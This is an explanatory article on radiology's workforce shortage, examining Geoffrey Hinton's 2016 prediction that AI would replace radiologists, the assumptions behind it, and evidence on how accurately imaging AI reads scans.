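# Radiology: a shortage of doctors after predictions that AI would replace them

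## What does a radiologist do, and which part of the work can software take over?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease and guide treatment, and they are responsible for their conclusions. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they do. Hospitals now use such software widely, yet they are short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates in its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* that the UK has 32 per cent fewer consultants (fully trained specialists) than it needs. How much of the job software could take over depends partly on how much of it is reading images.

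### The images and the people

A plain X-ray is a flat image in which bone shows white and air shows black. Computed tomography (CT) takes X-rays from all around the body, and a computer combines them into a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to make similar cross-sections, and shows soft tissue such as the brain more clearly. Ultrasound forms a live picture from echoes while an operator moves a probe over the skin. Mammography is an X-ray of the breast. Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer collects, as it does in many tumours. A complex CT scan may take a radiologist far longer to read than a plain X-ray, so the number of scans alone is a poor measure of work.

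A technologist, called a radiographer in the UK, usually operates the scanner. The US had 278,100 such jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Radiologic and MRI Technologists*, and the usual entry qualification is an associate's degree, which normally takes two years. In the US, technologists make the images and leave the interpretation to doctors. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* advises that non-physicians should not interpret scans, even under supervision. In the UK, some radiographers report plain X-rays after extra training.

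Diagnostic radiologists mainly read images. Interventional radiologists use images to steer needles and fine tubes through the body, for instance to open a blocked artery or pull a clot out of the brain after a stroke. Interventional radiologists hold about 800 of the UK's 4,400 full-time-equivalent consultant radiologist posts. Most diagnostic radiologists also take biopsies and drain fluid, and most interventional radiologists read some scans.

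Training is long in both countries. After medical school, an American radiologist works for a year as an intern and then spends four years in a diagnostic radiology residency. Most add a fellowship of a year or more in a narrower field. British doctors do two years of general training after medical school, followed by a radiology programme that should take five. Those who finished it between 2021 and 2025 took 5.8 years on average (median 5.4), partly because more trainees now work part time or take time out for research. An American who graduated from medical school in 2016 and went into radiology could not have practised independently before 2021. If a forecast changes how many graduates choose radiology, the number of working radiologists changes only after that delay.

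### One CT scan from start to finish

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has lost weight without trying and has pain in her upper abdomen. Her family doctor requests a CT scan on an electronic form, listing her symptoms and the question the scan should answer. Some request systems include software that compares the form with guidelines and suggests a more suitable test if there is one.

Next, a radiologist, or in some departments an experienced radiographer, decides whether the scan should go ahead. UK law requires a human being to justify every examination that uses radiation (Royal College of Radiologists, *The diagnostic radiology life cycle*, 2025). Whoever approves the scan usually also picks the protocol, which sets what part of the body to cover, whether to inject a dye that makes blood vessels and tumours stand out, and how long to wait after the injection. A suspected tumour of the pancreas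 calls for images at two set times after the injection, while a suspected kidney stone usually needs no dye. If the form is too vague to choose a protocol, the radiologist has to go back to the family doctor.

On the day of the scan, the technologist confirms the patient's identity and history, positions the patient, runs the scanner and checks the images before the patient leaves the table. The technologist then crops and realigns the images and sends them to the hospital's picture archive. Any AI tools the department has may run at this point. Their output usually appears as an extra labelled image beside the scan, and some tools move worrying scans up the queue.

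The radiologist opens the scan alongside the patient's earlier ones, scrolls through the cross-sections, measures anything suspicious and dictates a report, which speech-recognition software types. A trainee may do this first and issue a provisional report, which a senior radiologist later checks. The American College of Radiology recommends that the report answer the referring doctor's question and end with an "impression" that gives a diagnosis if possible, or a list of possible diagnoses if not, and any further tests that would help.

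The American College of Radiology advises radiologists to make sure that some findings arrive promptly, outside the usual channels and by telephone or in person if necessary. This applies when a patient needs urgent treatment (for a collapsed lung or a badly misplaced tube, for example), when the final reading contradicts a preliminary one, or when the radiologist finds something serious and unexpected that would get worse if nobody acted. If the scan shows a tumour in this patient's pancreas, the radiologist will probably discuss it again with surgeons and cancer doctors at a multidisciplinary meeting, where they agree on her treatment.

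### How radiologists spend their time

In a much-quoted Vancouver study, *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals in the autumn of 2012 and recorded each activity. The study covered about 154 hours over 20 working days, all on day shifts, and excluded interventional radiologists, as Yee reported in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (2013). Interpreting images took 36.4 per cent of the time. Preparing and monitoring studies took another 12.7 per cent, and image-guided procedures 10.9 per cent, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. Supervision, teaching, meetings and talks with other doctors took up much of the rest. Other staff interrupted the radiologists about six times an hour.

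Thirteen years later the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a higher share for the UK, where consultants spend 48 per cent of their time reporting, 31 per cent alone and 17 per cent with trainees. Multidisciplinary meetings take 16 per cent, or more than six hours a week. Advising other doctors and checking requests takes 10 per cent, and teaching away from the reporting desk takes about 6. The College describes these figures as estimated averages, so they are less reliable than timings by an observer. Individual jobs also vary widely. An earlier review of job plans in England found that reporting took 45 per cent of consultants' time on average, with a range from under 10 per cent to over 80.

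Whether the figure is "a third" or "two thirds" depends partly on which tasks are counted. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz combined the Vancouver data with a study of a single neuroradiology trainee at an academic hospital. He arrived at 66.7 per cent, but for "perform and interpret the study", a category that includes carrying out procedures as well as reading.

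The radiologists the Vancouver observer followed may also be unrepresentative. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, relied on the 36 per cent figure to argue that radiologists would turn to other tasks if software read scans faster. A reader replied beneath the republished article that hospital staff in 2012 are not typical, and that many radiologists now work entirely from home, reading scans and hardly speaking to patients or colleagues.

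Remote work has grown. Researchers reported at the American Roentgen Ray Society's annual meeting (ARRS, 2024) that 52 per cent of US radiologists with a say in hiring worked remotely in 2022, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Carey, in *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, reported a job-board firm's count of 4,333 US advertisements from early 2026, in which 49.3 per cent of posts at groups owned by private equity required no physical presence, compared with 12.8 per cent at hospital systems. In the UK, 654 consultants, about a tenth of the total, work mainly for companies that read scans remotely.

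These counts don't measure how remote radiologists divide their hours, and many work remotely for only part of the week. In one survey of 424 breast radiologists, a third had workstations at home and used them for about a quarter of their clinical time, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology*. Academic radiologists also mix on-site and remote work. In *Current Trends in Remote and Flexible Work Options in Radiology* (2024), 73 per cent of respondents did some remote work, although only 205 of the 981 people invited replied.

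The Vancouver figure of 36 per cent describes radiologists on site at a hospital by day, and it probably understates reading time for the profession as a whole. Langlotz also tried 80 per cent to correct for the data's tilt towards academic radiology, but that number is an assumption. If software halved reading time, a radiologist who reads for 36 per cent of the day would get back 18 per cent of it, and one who reads for 80 per cent would get back 40 per cent.

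### How an imaging model works

An imaging model is usually a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Developers collect thousands of past images and label each one, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", based on expert readings or laboratory tests on tissue. The network takes in an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. A training program compares that number with the label and shifts every weight slightly to bring the answer closer. After many rounds, the developers measure accuracy on images they had kept out of training. Developers trained CheXNet, a pneumonia model from 2017, this way on more than 100,000 chest X-rays.

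The finished model returns a score, sometimes with a coloured patch over the suspicious area. The developers choose a threshold, and the software raises a flag whenever the score exceeds it. The software normally doesn't explain its flags, so a radiologist who disagrees with one has little reasoning to examine. Knowable Magazine describes such networks as "black box" systems for this reason.

Most models on the market detect one finding in one kind of image. In the example above, a tool that flags liver tumours would not check the pancreas, so the absence of a flag would not mean the pancreas was healthy. Mousa points out that a radiologist would need dozens of separate models to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

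A newer type of model drafts the whole report. Developers train it on scans paired with the reports that radiologists wrote about them, and it generates text describing whatever a scan appears to show. The radiologist edits the draft and signs it. The output is much closer to what a radiologist produces, but it is harder to check than a yes-or-no answer, because a fluent draft can leave out a finding, put it on the wrong side of the body or describe one that is not there.

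### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Two numbers describe how accurate a yes-or-no test is. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a claim about one means little without the other.

Neither number tells a doctor how likely it is that a flagged patient is ill. That depends on how common the disease is:

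share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. For example, a good test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent might be used on 10,000 people.

| How common the disease is | People ill | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
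|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The test is the same in each row. When the disease is rare, there are so many healthy people that the 5 per cent wrongly flagged far outnumber the few who are ill, and a doctor has to sort through hundreds of false alarms to find nine patients.

False flags add up when a hospital runs many single-finding models at once. If it ran 50 of them on every scan, each with a specificity of 95 per cent, a healthy patient would get two or three false flags on average.

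### What the tools are allowed to do

Products also differ in how much they leave to the doctor. Triage tools move urgent scans, such as one with a probable brain haemorrhage, to the front of the queue, but the radiologist still reads every scan. Assistive tools mark a spot, take a measurement or offer a draft, which the radiologist can accept or ignore. An autonomous tool's result stands without a doctor reading the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear medical devices before companies can sell them, requires a licensed physician to read the scan when a triage or assistive tool is used. Mousa's example of an autonomous tool, IDx-DR, comes from outside radiology. It checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and refers the patient to an eye specialist if the picture is poor.

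By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 devices that use AI, and roughly three-quarters of them were for radiology. In the UK, 75 per cent of radiology departments used AI in 2025. The most common use was to help interpret images, in 58 per cent of departments, while 41 per cent used it when acquiring images, 26 per cent to set priorities and only 11 per cent to draft reports.

Software could also take over work that comes before the reading. Langlotz cites research in which software could have chosen the protocol for 69 per cent of imaging studies, with 95 per cent accuracy. Langlotz also expects other tools to summarise patients' records and pass on urgent results. None of the applications Langlotz considers would take a biopsy or replace the radiologist at a multidisciplinary meeting.

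## What exactly was predicted in 2016, and what did the forecast assume?

Hinton made his remark in Toronto in autumn 2016, at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference. He was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who also worked for Google, and had spent decades on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Two other pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, shared the stage with him. The audience gave all three a standing ovation when they came up to receive an award, according to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence*.

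In 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He said this was because it could "get a lot more experience", according to a lightly paraphrased quotation in an online forum thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* The New Republic quotes him as then adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He also compared radiologists to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down".

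Nobody on the stage objected. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the argument seemed compelling at the time because deep learning's success with images had set off the new wave of interest in AI. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* points out that the video shows Sutton nodding.

Later accounts often leave out Hinton's remark that it might be ten years. A New York Times article of May 2025, which Malaysia's Star reprinted as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, opens with only the five-year date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, gives the limit as "10 at most", which is firmer than "might be". AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes his forecast as AI doing everything radiologists can do, but he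 said only that it would do better than they did, without saying at what.

The longer limit ran out in late 2026. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, noted at the time that radiologists were still in demand, although the shortage they describe in detail, about 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, is of technologists. In the forum thread, however, Hinton's forecast is taken to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. On that reading, Hinton could have been right even if a country employed more radiologists than ever.

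### Other forecasts of the time

In September 2016 the New England Journal of Medicine, one of the journals doctors read most, published a forecast similar to Hinton's. Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016), in *Predicting the Future*, wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" (pathologists examine tissue samples). Ziad Obermeyer was an emergency physician at Harvard. Ezekiel Emanuel, of the University of Pennsylvania, had helped design the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law.

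They set out their reasoning more fully than Hinton did. They wrote that radiologists and pathologists "focus largely on interpreting digitized images", which a hospital can feed straight into software. They expected huge image collections and recent advances in computer vision to soon make the software more accurate than people. They believed radiology was already partway there, and cited a 2008 trial on mammograms as evidence that an algorithm could replace the second radiologist in double reading, in which two radiologists read the same scan independently. They also expected patient-safety campaigners to support the software, since it works as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. The timescale they gave was "years, not decades".

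The same article contains a good reason to doubt that timescale. Obermeyer and Emanuel expected software to take longer, about a decade, to improve diagnosis in general, partly because developers would have to build and validate a separate model for each diagnosis. They treated radiology as easier because its questions often have a yes-or-no answer, such as malignant or benign. But a single abdominal CT scan raises dozens of such questions, and most need their own model, so radiology faced the same obstacle.

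Emanuel repeated the forecast to radiologists at the American College of Radiology's annual meeting and in its journal, where he called machine learning the "most potent threat" to the specialty. He compared it with driverless cars, which he said had gone from being doubted to being a reality in ten years. *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*, an article in the trade journal Applied Radiology, objected that Emanuel was an expert in neither machine learning nor radiology. That objection doesn't apply to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom the same article quotes. Ng had told The Economist that a highly trained radiologist might be in greater danger from machines than the radiologist's own executive assistant.

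In 2019 the investor Vinod Khosla went further at another Toronto event, telling the audience that "radiologists are toast" (Dworetzky, 2019). He said that anyone still practising radiology in ten years, in 2029, would be killing patients every day because software would be so much better.

### Those who disagreed

The radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol replied in the medical journal JAMA in November 2016. They accepted that software would take over some reading of scans. Radiologists, they wrote, "must allow themselves to be displaced by computers" to avoid being replaced, and should hand over simple tasks such as looking for lung cancer on screening CT scans. But they disagreed about what radiologists are for. They argued that a radiologist's product is medical information and the image is only a means to it, so "information specialists" would be a better name, according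 to the summary of the article in *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'*.

Jha and Topol also proposed merging radiology with pathology into one discipline that would manage AI and medical data, according to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* They expected resistance because the two specialties, which are still separate, have their own training, traditions, accreditation and payment. Ridley's *How can radiologists prepare for future of AI?* reports that in a later article they described the radiologist's new task as explaining a scan using everything else known about the patient, including genetic data.

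Gans and two fellow economists, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, answered Hinton in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They regard AI as a cheap source of predictions, where a prediction can be a judgement about something unknown in the present, such as whether a spot is a tumour. A decision needs more than that. They named five roles that would stay with people in the short and medium term:

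- choosing the image
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting what the software produces
- training the software on new technologies
- overruling the software, perhaps because of information it lacks

The three economists expected people to fill these roles, but not necessarily radiologists. Other specialists might take them over, or a new occupation might appear, such as a combined radiologist and pathologist who also analyses biopsies. Gans admits that when he reread the book, he was relieved to find that they had not simply repeated Hinton.

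### Four claims in one forecast

Hinton's few sentences amount to an argument with four steps:

1. Software will read medical images better than radiologists.
2. Reading images is the radiologist's job.
3. Hospitals will therefore need fewer radiologists.
4. Medicine should stop training radiologists now.

Hinton stated only the first and last of these claims, and the last doesn't follow from the first without something like the two in between. Obermeyer and Emanuel stated the first two and a softer version of the third, since they wrote about displacing work rather than people. They gave no advice about training.

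Hinton expected software to read scans better than radiologists because a network can train on far more scans than a person could look at in a career. That is a good reason where developers have very many images with reliable labels. Gans argues that this is true for only a minority of findings, and that for many others software can't yet make predictions reliable enough to use. Software might therefore beat radiologists at detecting lung nodules but be no help with most of the other things a chest scan can show. Hinton's argument depends on software being better at reading the whole scan, not just at answering one question about it.

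Even if software read every scan perfectly, hospitals could do without radiologists only if radiologists did little else. In the Vancouver study, other work took up most of their day. The labour economist David Autor told The New York Times that predictions that AI will take jobs often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do" (quoted in the blog New Savanna, 2025). Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks, and that doctors who save time on one task spend more time on the others.

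That reply is a better argument that the occupation would survive than that individual radiologists would keep their jobs. In a department of 25 radiologists who spent 36 per cent of the day reading images, as those in Vancouver did, software that read images perfectly would leave enough work for 16. If they spent 80 per cent of the day reading, it would leave enough for five. The others would keep their jobs only if the rest of the work grew to fill their time, as Herpfer expects.

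Hinton's argument also assumes that hospitals could let software read scans without a doctor. The US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A rule like that can keep radiologists reading scans long after software has become better at it.

The forecast assumed that less work per scan would mean fewer radiologists. But the number of radiologists a hospital needs also depends on how many scans it does. If software halves the reading time and doctors order twice as many scans, the total reading hours stay the same. Hinton himself now puts this objection first. It holds only while a radiologist still reads each scan. Where software reads alone, rising demand creates work for radiologists only through the consultations and procedures that the extra scans lead to.

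Deciding to stop training radiologists requires knowing when demand for them will fall and whether there are enough of them until then, even for someone sure that it will fall. Hinton's only support on the second point was that "we've got plenty", which is a claim about staffing rather than computers.

Hinton's uncertainty about timing also weakens his advice to stop training radiologists. His five-year forecast had software overtaking radiologists in 2021, just as the American medical graduates of 2016 could begin to practise. If he had been sure of that date, closing the training programmes would have done little harm. But he allowed that it might take ten years, in which case the United States would have gone without the radiologists qualifying from 2021 to 2025 while it still needed people to read scans.

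Wrongly stopping training is also a worse mistake than training too many radiologists. Surplus radiologists would have to find other work, but a country that stopped training them and turned out to be wrong would wait at least five years for the first new ones. The Decoder similarly argues that patient care today could have suffered severely if medicine had followed the advice to stop training radiologists.

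A student who entered American radiology training in 2016 and expected the work to vanish in 2026 faced five years of training for about five years of practice. That student had good reason to take Hinton seriously, even though a health ministry would have been reckless to act on his prediction.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. He takes the prediction to be that AI will perform the diagnostic task without human intervention, and he considers that within Hinton's expertise. The prescription, to stop training radiologists, depends on many things outside it. Gans complains that scientists often turn what they know into calls for action that they don't fully understand. Even Gans's version of the prediction goes slightly beyond computer science, because whether anyone intervenes depends on laws and insurers as well as on accuracy. The distinction is still useful, because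 Hinton knew a great deal about what neural networks could learn but had no special knowledge of how radiologists spend their day, how many scans doctors would order, or how many radiologists were about to retire.

### What Hinton has said since

When The New York Times asked Hinton about the forecast in May 2025, he replied by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to do most image interpretation, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

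If Hinton meant only image analysis, his claim about reading scans can still be defended. But his advice to stop training radiologists then had no basis, unless he also believed that image analysis was nearly all they did.

In June 2026 Hinton confirmed that he had believed something close to that. "I didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do," he said on the Big Technology podcast, according to the transcript *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former doctoral student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job interpreting scans, where he never talked to anyone. Hinton called the forecast a "bad prediction" and said it also failed because health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes cheaper or easier to get. As AI helps radiologists read faster, hospitals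 do more scans.

He told the interviewer that he had been "way early" but still thought AI would eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on perhaps a few very tricky ones. That goes well beyond the partnership he described in 2025, though he may have meant the partnership as an intermediate stage. Radiologists would still have other work, such as discussing treatment with patients. Asked whether there would be more of them or fewer, he said he didn't know for sure.

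Hinton has not set a firm new date either. At another event he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* Tripling his original five years would move the forecast to about 2031.

Hinton is still imprecise about the details. He said on the podcast that regulators had approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. The FDA had cleared roughly ten times as many AI devices for radiology, although not all of them interpret images. He also recalled the 2016 remark as "just a lecture at a hospital", not a public statement. He may well have made the forecast at a hospital too, but the famous version comes from the conference video.

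### The forecast returns in 2026

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. On 25 March 2026, at a forum held by Crain's New York Business, he said that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulations. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reported that under his proposal, software would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would look only at those it flagged as abnormal. Katz expected "major savings" and wider access to breast screening. He asked the other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to press New York State to allow it. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital group with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

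Katz's claim was narrower than Hinton's, since it covered only two kinds of image and did not address the training of radiologists. But it was bolder in treating the change as already possible, with the law as the remaining obstacle. Under his plan, the software would clear scans on its own, so no radiologist would see a cancer it missed.

Radiologists objected at once. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that having AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients, and accused hospital managers of being easily duped by AI companies. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to lead, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reported from a conference in April. The Doctors Council, the union that represents Katz's doctors, asked management to "value healers over algorithms".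 Both sides have money or jobs at stake. Katz has to pay for radiologists, whose cost has risen along with demand for scans, and his critics are radiologists or speak for doctors.

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network north of New York City, was on the same panel. He said that the breast-screening software his hospitals use is "actually better than human beings", and that when it clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The summary of *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* began "Hospital CEOs say AI Could Replace Radiologists" and listed Scott and Lubarsky beside Katz.

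Lubarsky's figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on how many of the women had cancer. If 50 in every 10,000 had it, 3 errors would mean that the software found about 94 per cent of the cancers, while clearing everybody would produce 50 errors. If only 10 in every 10,000 had it, 3 errors would mean that the software missed 30 per cent of them. The figure also leaves out how many healthy women the software flags.

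In April Lubarsky said that the headlines had misrepresented him. He told an interviewer at a health-management conference in Chicago that in low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan, AI reads correctly 99.97 per cent of the time, "as good as a radiologist". He had given the same figure before, but had then described the software as better than a radiologist. He wanted to stop paying radiologists for routine negative scans so that they could concentrate on difficult ones. "We are not getting rid of a single radiologist," he said, according to DistilINFO's *AI Will Not Replace Radiologists, CEO Says*. His hospitals were sending patients to competitors because they had too few people to do the work.

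## Does AI now read scans better than radiologists?

Katz and Lubarsky both rely on the first of Hinton's claims, that software reads scans better than radiologists. Software now matches specialists on many single questions, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. The best general AI models also name the right disease on difficult cases almost as often as radiologists do. The evidence is weaker for the whole task of finding everything that matters on an ordinary scan and reporting it.

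Many well-known criticisms of imaging AI concern models from 2017 and 2018. Those models show why a high test score can mislead, but they are a poor guide to current software.

### CheXNet

In November 2017, a year after Hinton's remark, a Stanford team that included Andrew Ng and Curtis Langlotz released the pneumonia model CheXNet. In Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Kubota (2017) wrote that the model diagnosed pneumonia better than expert radiologists working alone.

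*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) used 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, published by the US National Institutes of Health. A program, rather than radiologists, had labelled the images by searching the old written reports for words such as "pneumonia" and trying to allow for phrases such as "no sign of". The team shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, trained the network on 98,637 of them and kept 420 for the test.

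Four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, marked the same 420 images. The team had no independent answer, such as a laboratory result, so it scored each reader, human or software, by agreement with each of the other four. The score was the F1, which combines precision (the share of a reader's positive calls that are right) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

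On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was barely statistically significant, and one of the four radiologists outscored CheXNet with 0.442.

All these scores are low. Two readers get an F1 of 0.4 if each calls ten X-rays pneumonia and they agree on only four. The radiologists disagreed about which images showed pneumonia, partly because the condition is hard to see on an X-ray and partly because the test gave them limited information. They had no patient history, whereas a doctor normally knows whether the patient has a fever and a cough. They also had no side view, which up to 15 per cent of accurate diagnoses require. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged both limits.

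A year later much the same team ran a better comparison with a successor, CheXNeXt. This time the majority vote of three chest specialists served as the correct answer, and the team compared the software with six other qualified radiologists and three senior trainees, from three institutions. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1.

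CheXNeXt matched the readers on 10 of 14 findings, did better on one (a partly collapsed lung) and did worse on three (an enlarged heart, emphysema and a hiatal hernia). On pneumonia it scored 0.851 to their 0.823, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The readers took an average of 240 minutes to read the 420 images, and the software took 1.5 minutes. The results supported the claim that the software was about as good as radiologists on most of a fixed list of findings, a weaker claim than the one Stanford had announced in 2017.

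### Why early test scores were too high

The first problem was the accuracy of the labels. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, checked 50 NIH images from each category. Only 60 per cent of the images labelled "pneumonia" could plausibly show it on a generous reading, and 50 per cent on a stricter one. For emphysema, a lung disease, the generous figure was 14 per cent. Most of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, because the labelling program had matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. A single radiologist may misjudge faint shadows, but is unlikely to confuse these two conditions.

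If the test labels come from the same faulty process as the training labels, copying the mistakes raises a network's score. CheXNet's AUC for emphysema was 0.937 against the NIH labels. Against labels from specialists, CheXNeXt scored 0.704 and the radiologists 0.911. The networks and test images also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole drop, but they probably explain much of it.

Oakden-Rayner also found that in 80 per cent of the images correctly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the patient already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The labels did not distinguish these patients from those without a drain. A network can score well on such images by learning to spot the tube, but the patients who urgently need an alarm are those without one. The images were also less varied than you might expect from their number, since 43 per cent of the patients supplied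 84 per cent of them.

Test designers can raise scores further by leaving out images on which experts disagree. They have a practical reason to do so, since they can't mark an answer without an agreed solution. But any reader is most likely to make mistakes on those images, and hospitals have to report on them too.

Testing one finding at a time also makes software look better than it is. A model's score on a pneumonia test doesn't drop if it misses a tumour in the same image. Even for a single finding, an AUC averages performance over all thresholds, while a hospital has to choose one, so *Nuances of interpreting X-ray analysis by deep learning* criticises researchers who compare models by AUC alone.

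### The second hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of whether such software works at hospitals other than those it was trained on, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained one version on chest X-rays from the NIH's hospital, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and one on both. The study used 158,323 X-rays in all, including some from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives each version's AUC on patients whose X-rays were not used to train it.

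| Training images | Same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

People usually quote the combined model's fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 as evidence that software gets worse when it moves to a new hospital. The explanation involves how often X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, which was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent at the NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to be ill got an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. A network could apply much the same rule because it can tell where an image comes from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to name the hospital, it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for both, helped by details such as the markers that show left and right.

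They then picked patients so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the model did as well in Indiana as it did at those two. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one of the two, the model's score there and at the other hospital combined rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

So the score of 0.931 did not measure how well the software recognised pneumonia. The combined model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse. The models trained at a single hospital give better evidence of a real loss, since both did significantly worse at the other hospital. Their smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

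Developers can reduce this problem by training on images from many hospitals and testing on images from others. Many now do, but the problem persists. In October 2026, Yesil reported in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* that prostate cancer models can match experts across several countries, but that their accuracy drops sharply at hospitals with poor-quality scans.

### General models on difficult cases

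CheXNeXt could give only the 14 answers its developers had trained it to give. The general multimodal models behind popular chatbots, which accept images as well as text, can in principle name any disease. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India wrote a test for them, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), in which the reader has to name the disease in 50 deliberately difficult cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays).

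In September 2025 *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that qualified radiologists got 83 per cent of its test cases right, trainees 45 per cent and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30 per cent. GPT-5 did best on MRI (45 per cent) and worst on CT (22 per cent).

Those results were out of date within two months. In November the lab gave the same 50 cases to Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which scored 51 per cent in its web version and averaged 57 per cent over three runs at a higher reasoning setting. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that it was the first general model to outperform the trainees. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix and wrongly concluded that one segment of bowel had slid inside the next. Gemini located the appendix, described its swollen wall,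 ruled out five similar conditions and made the correct diagnosis.

In July 2026 the lab released a larger version, RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases, and compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Models and radiologists also rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of 2,000 possible points, the radiologists got 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. If confidence is ignored, Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers almost equalled the radiologists'.

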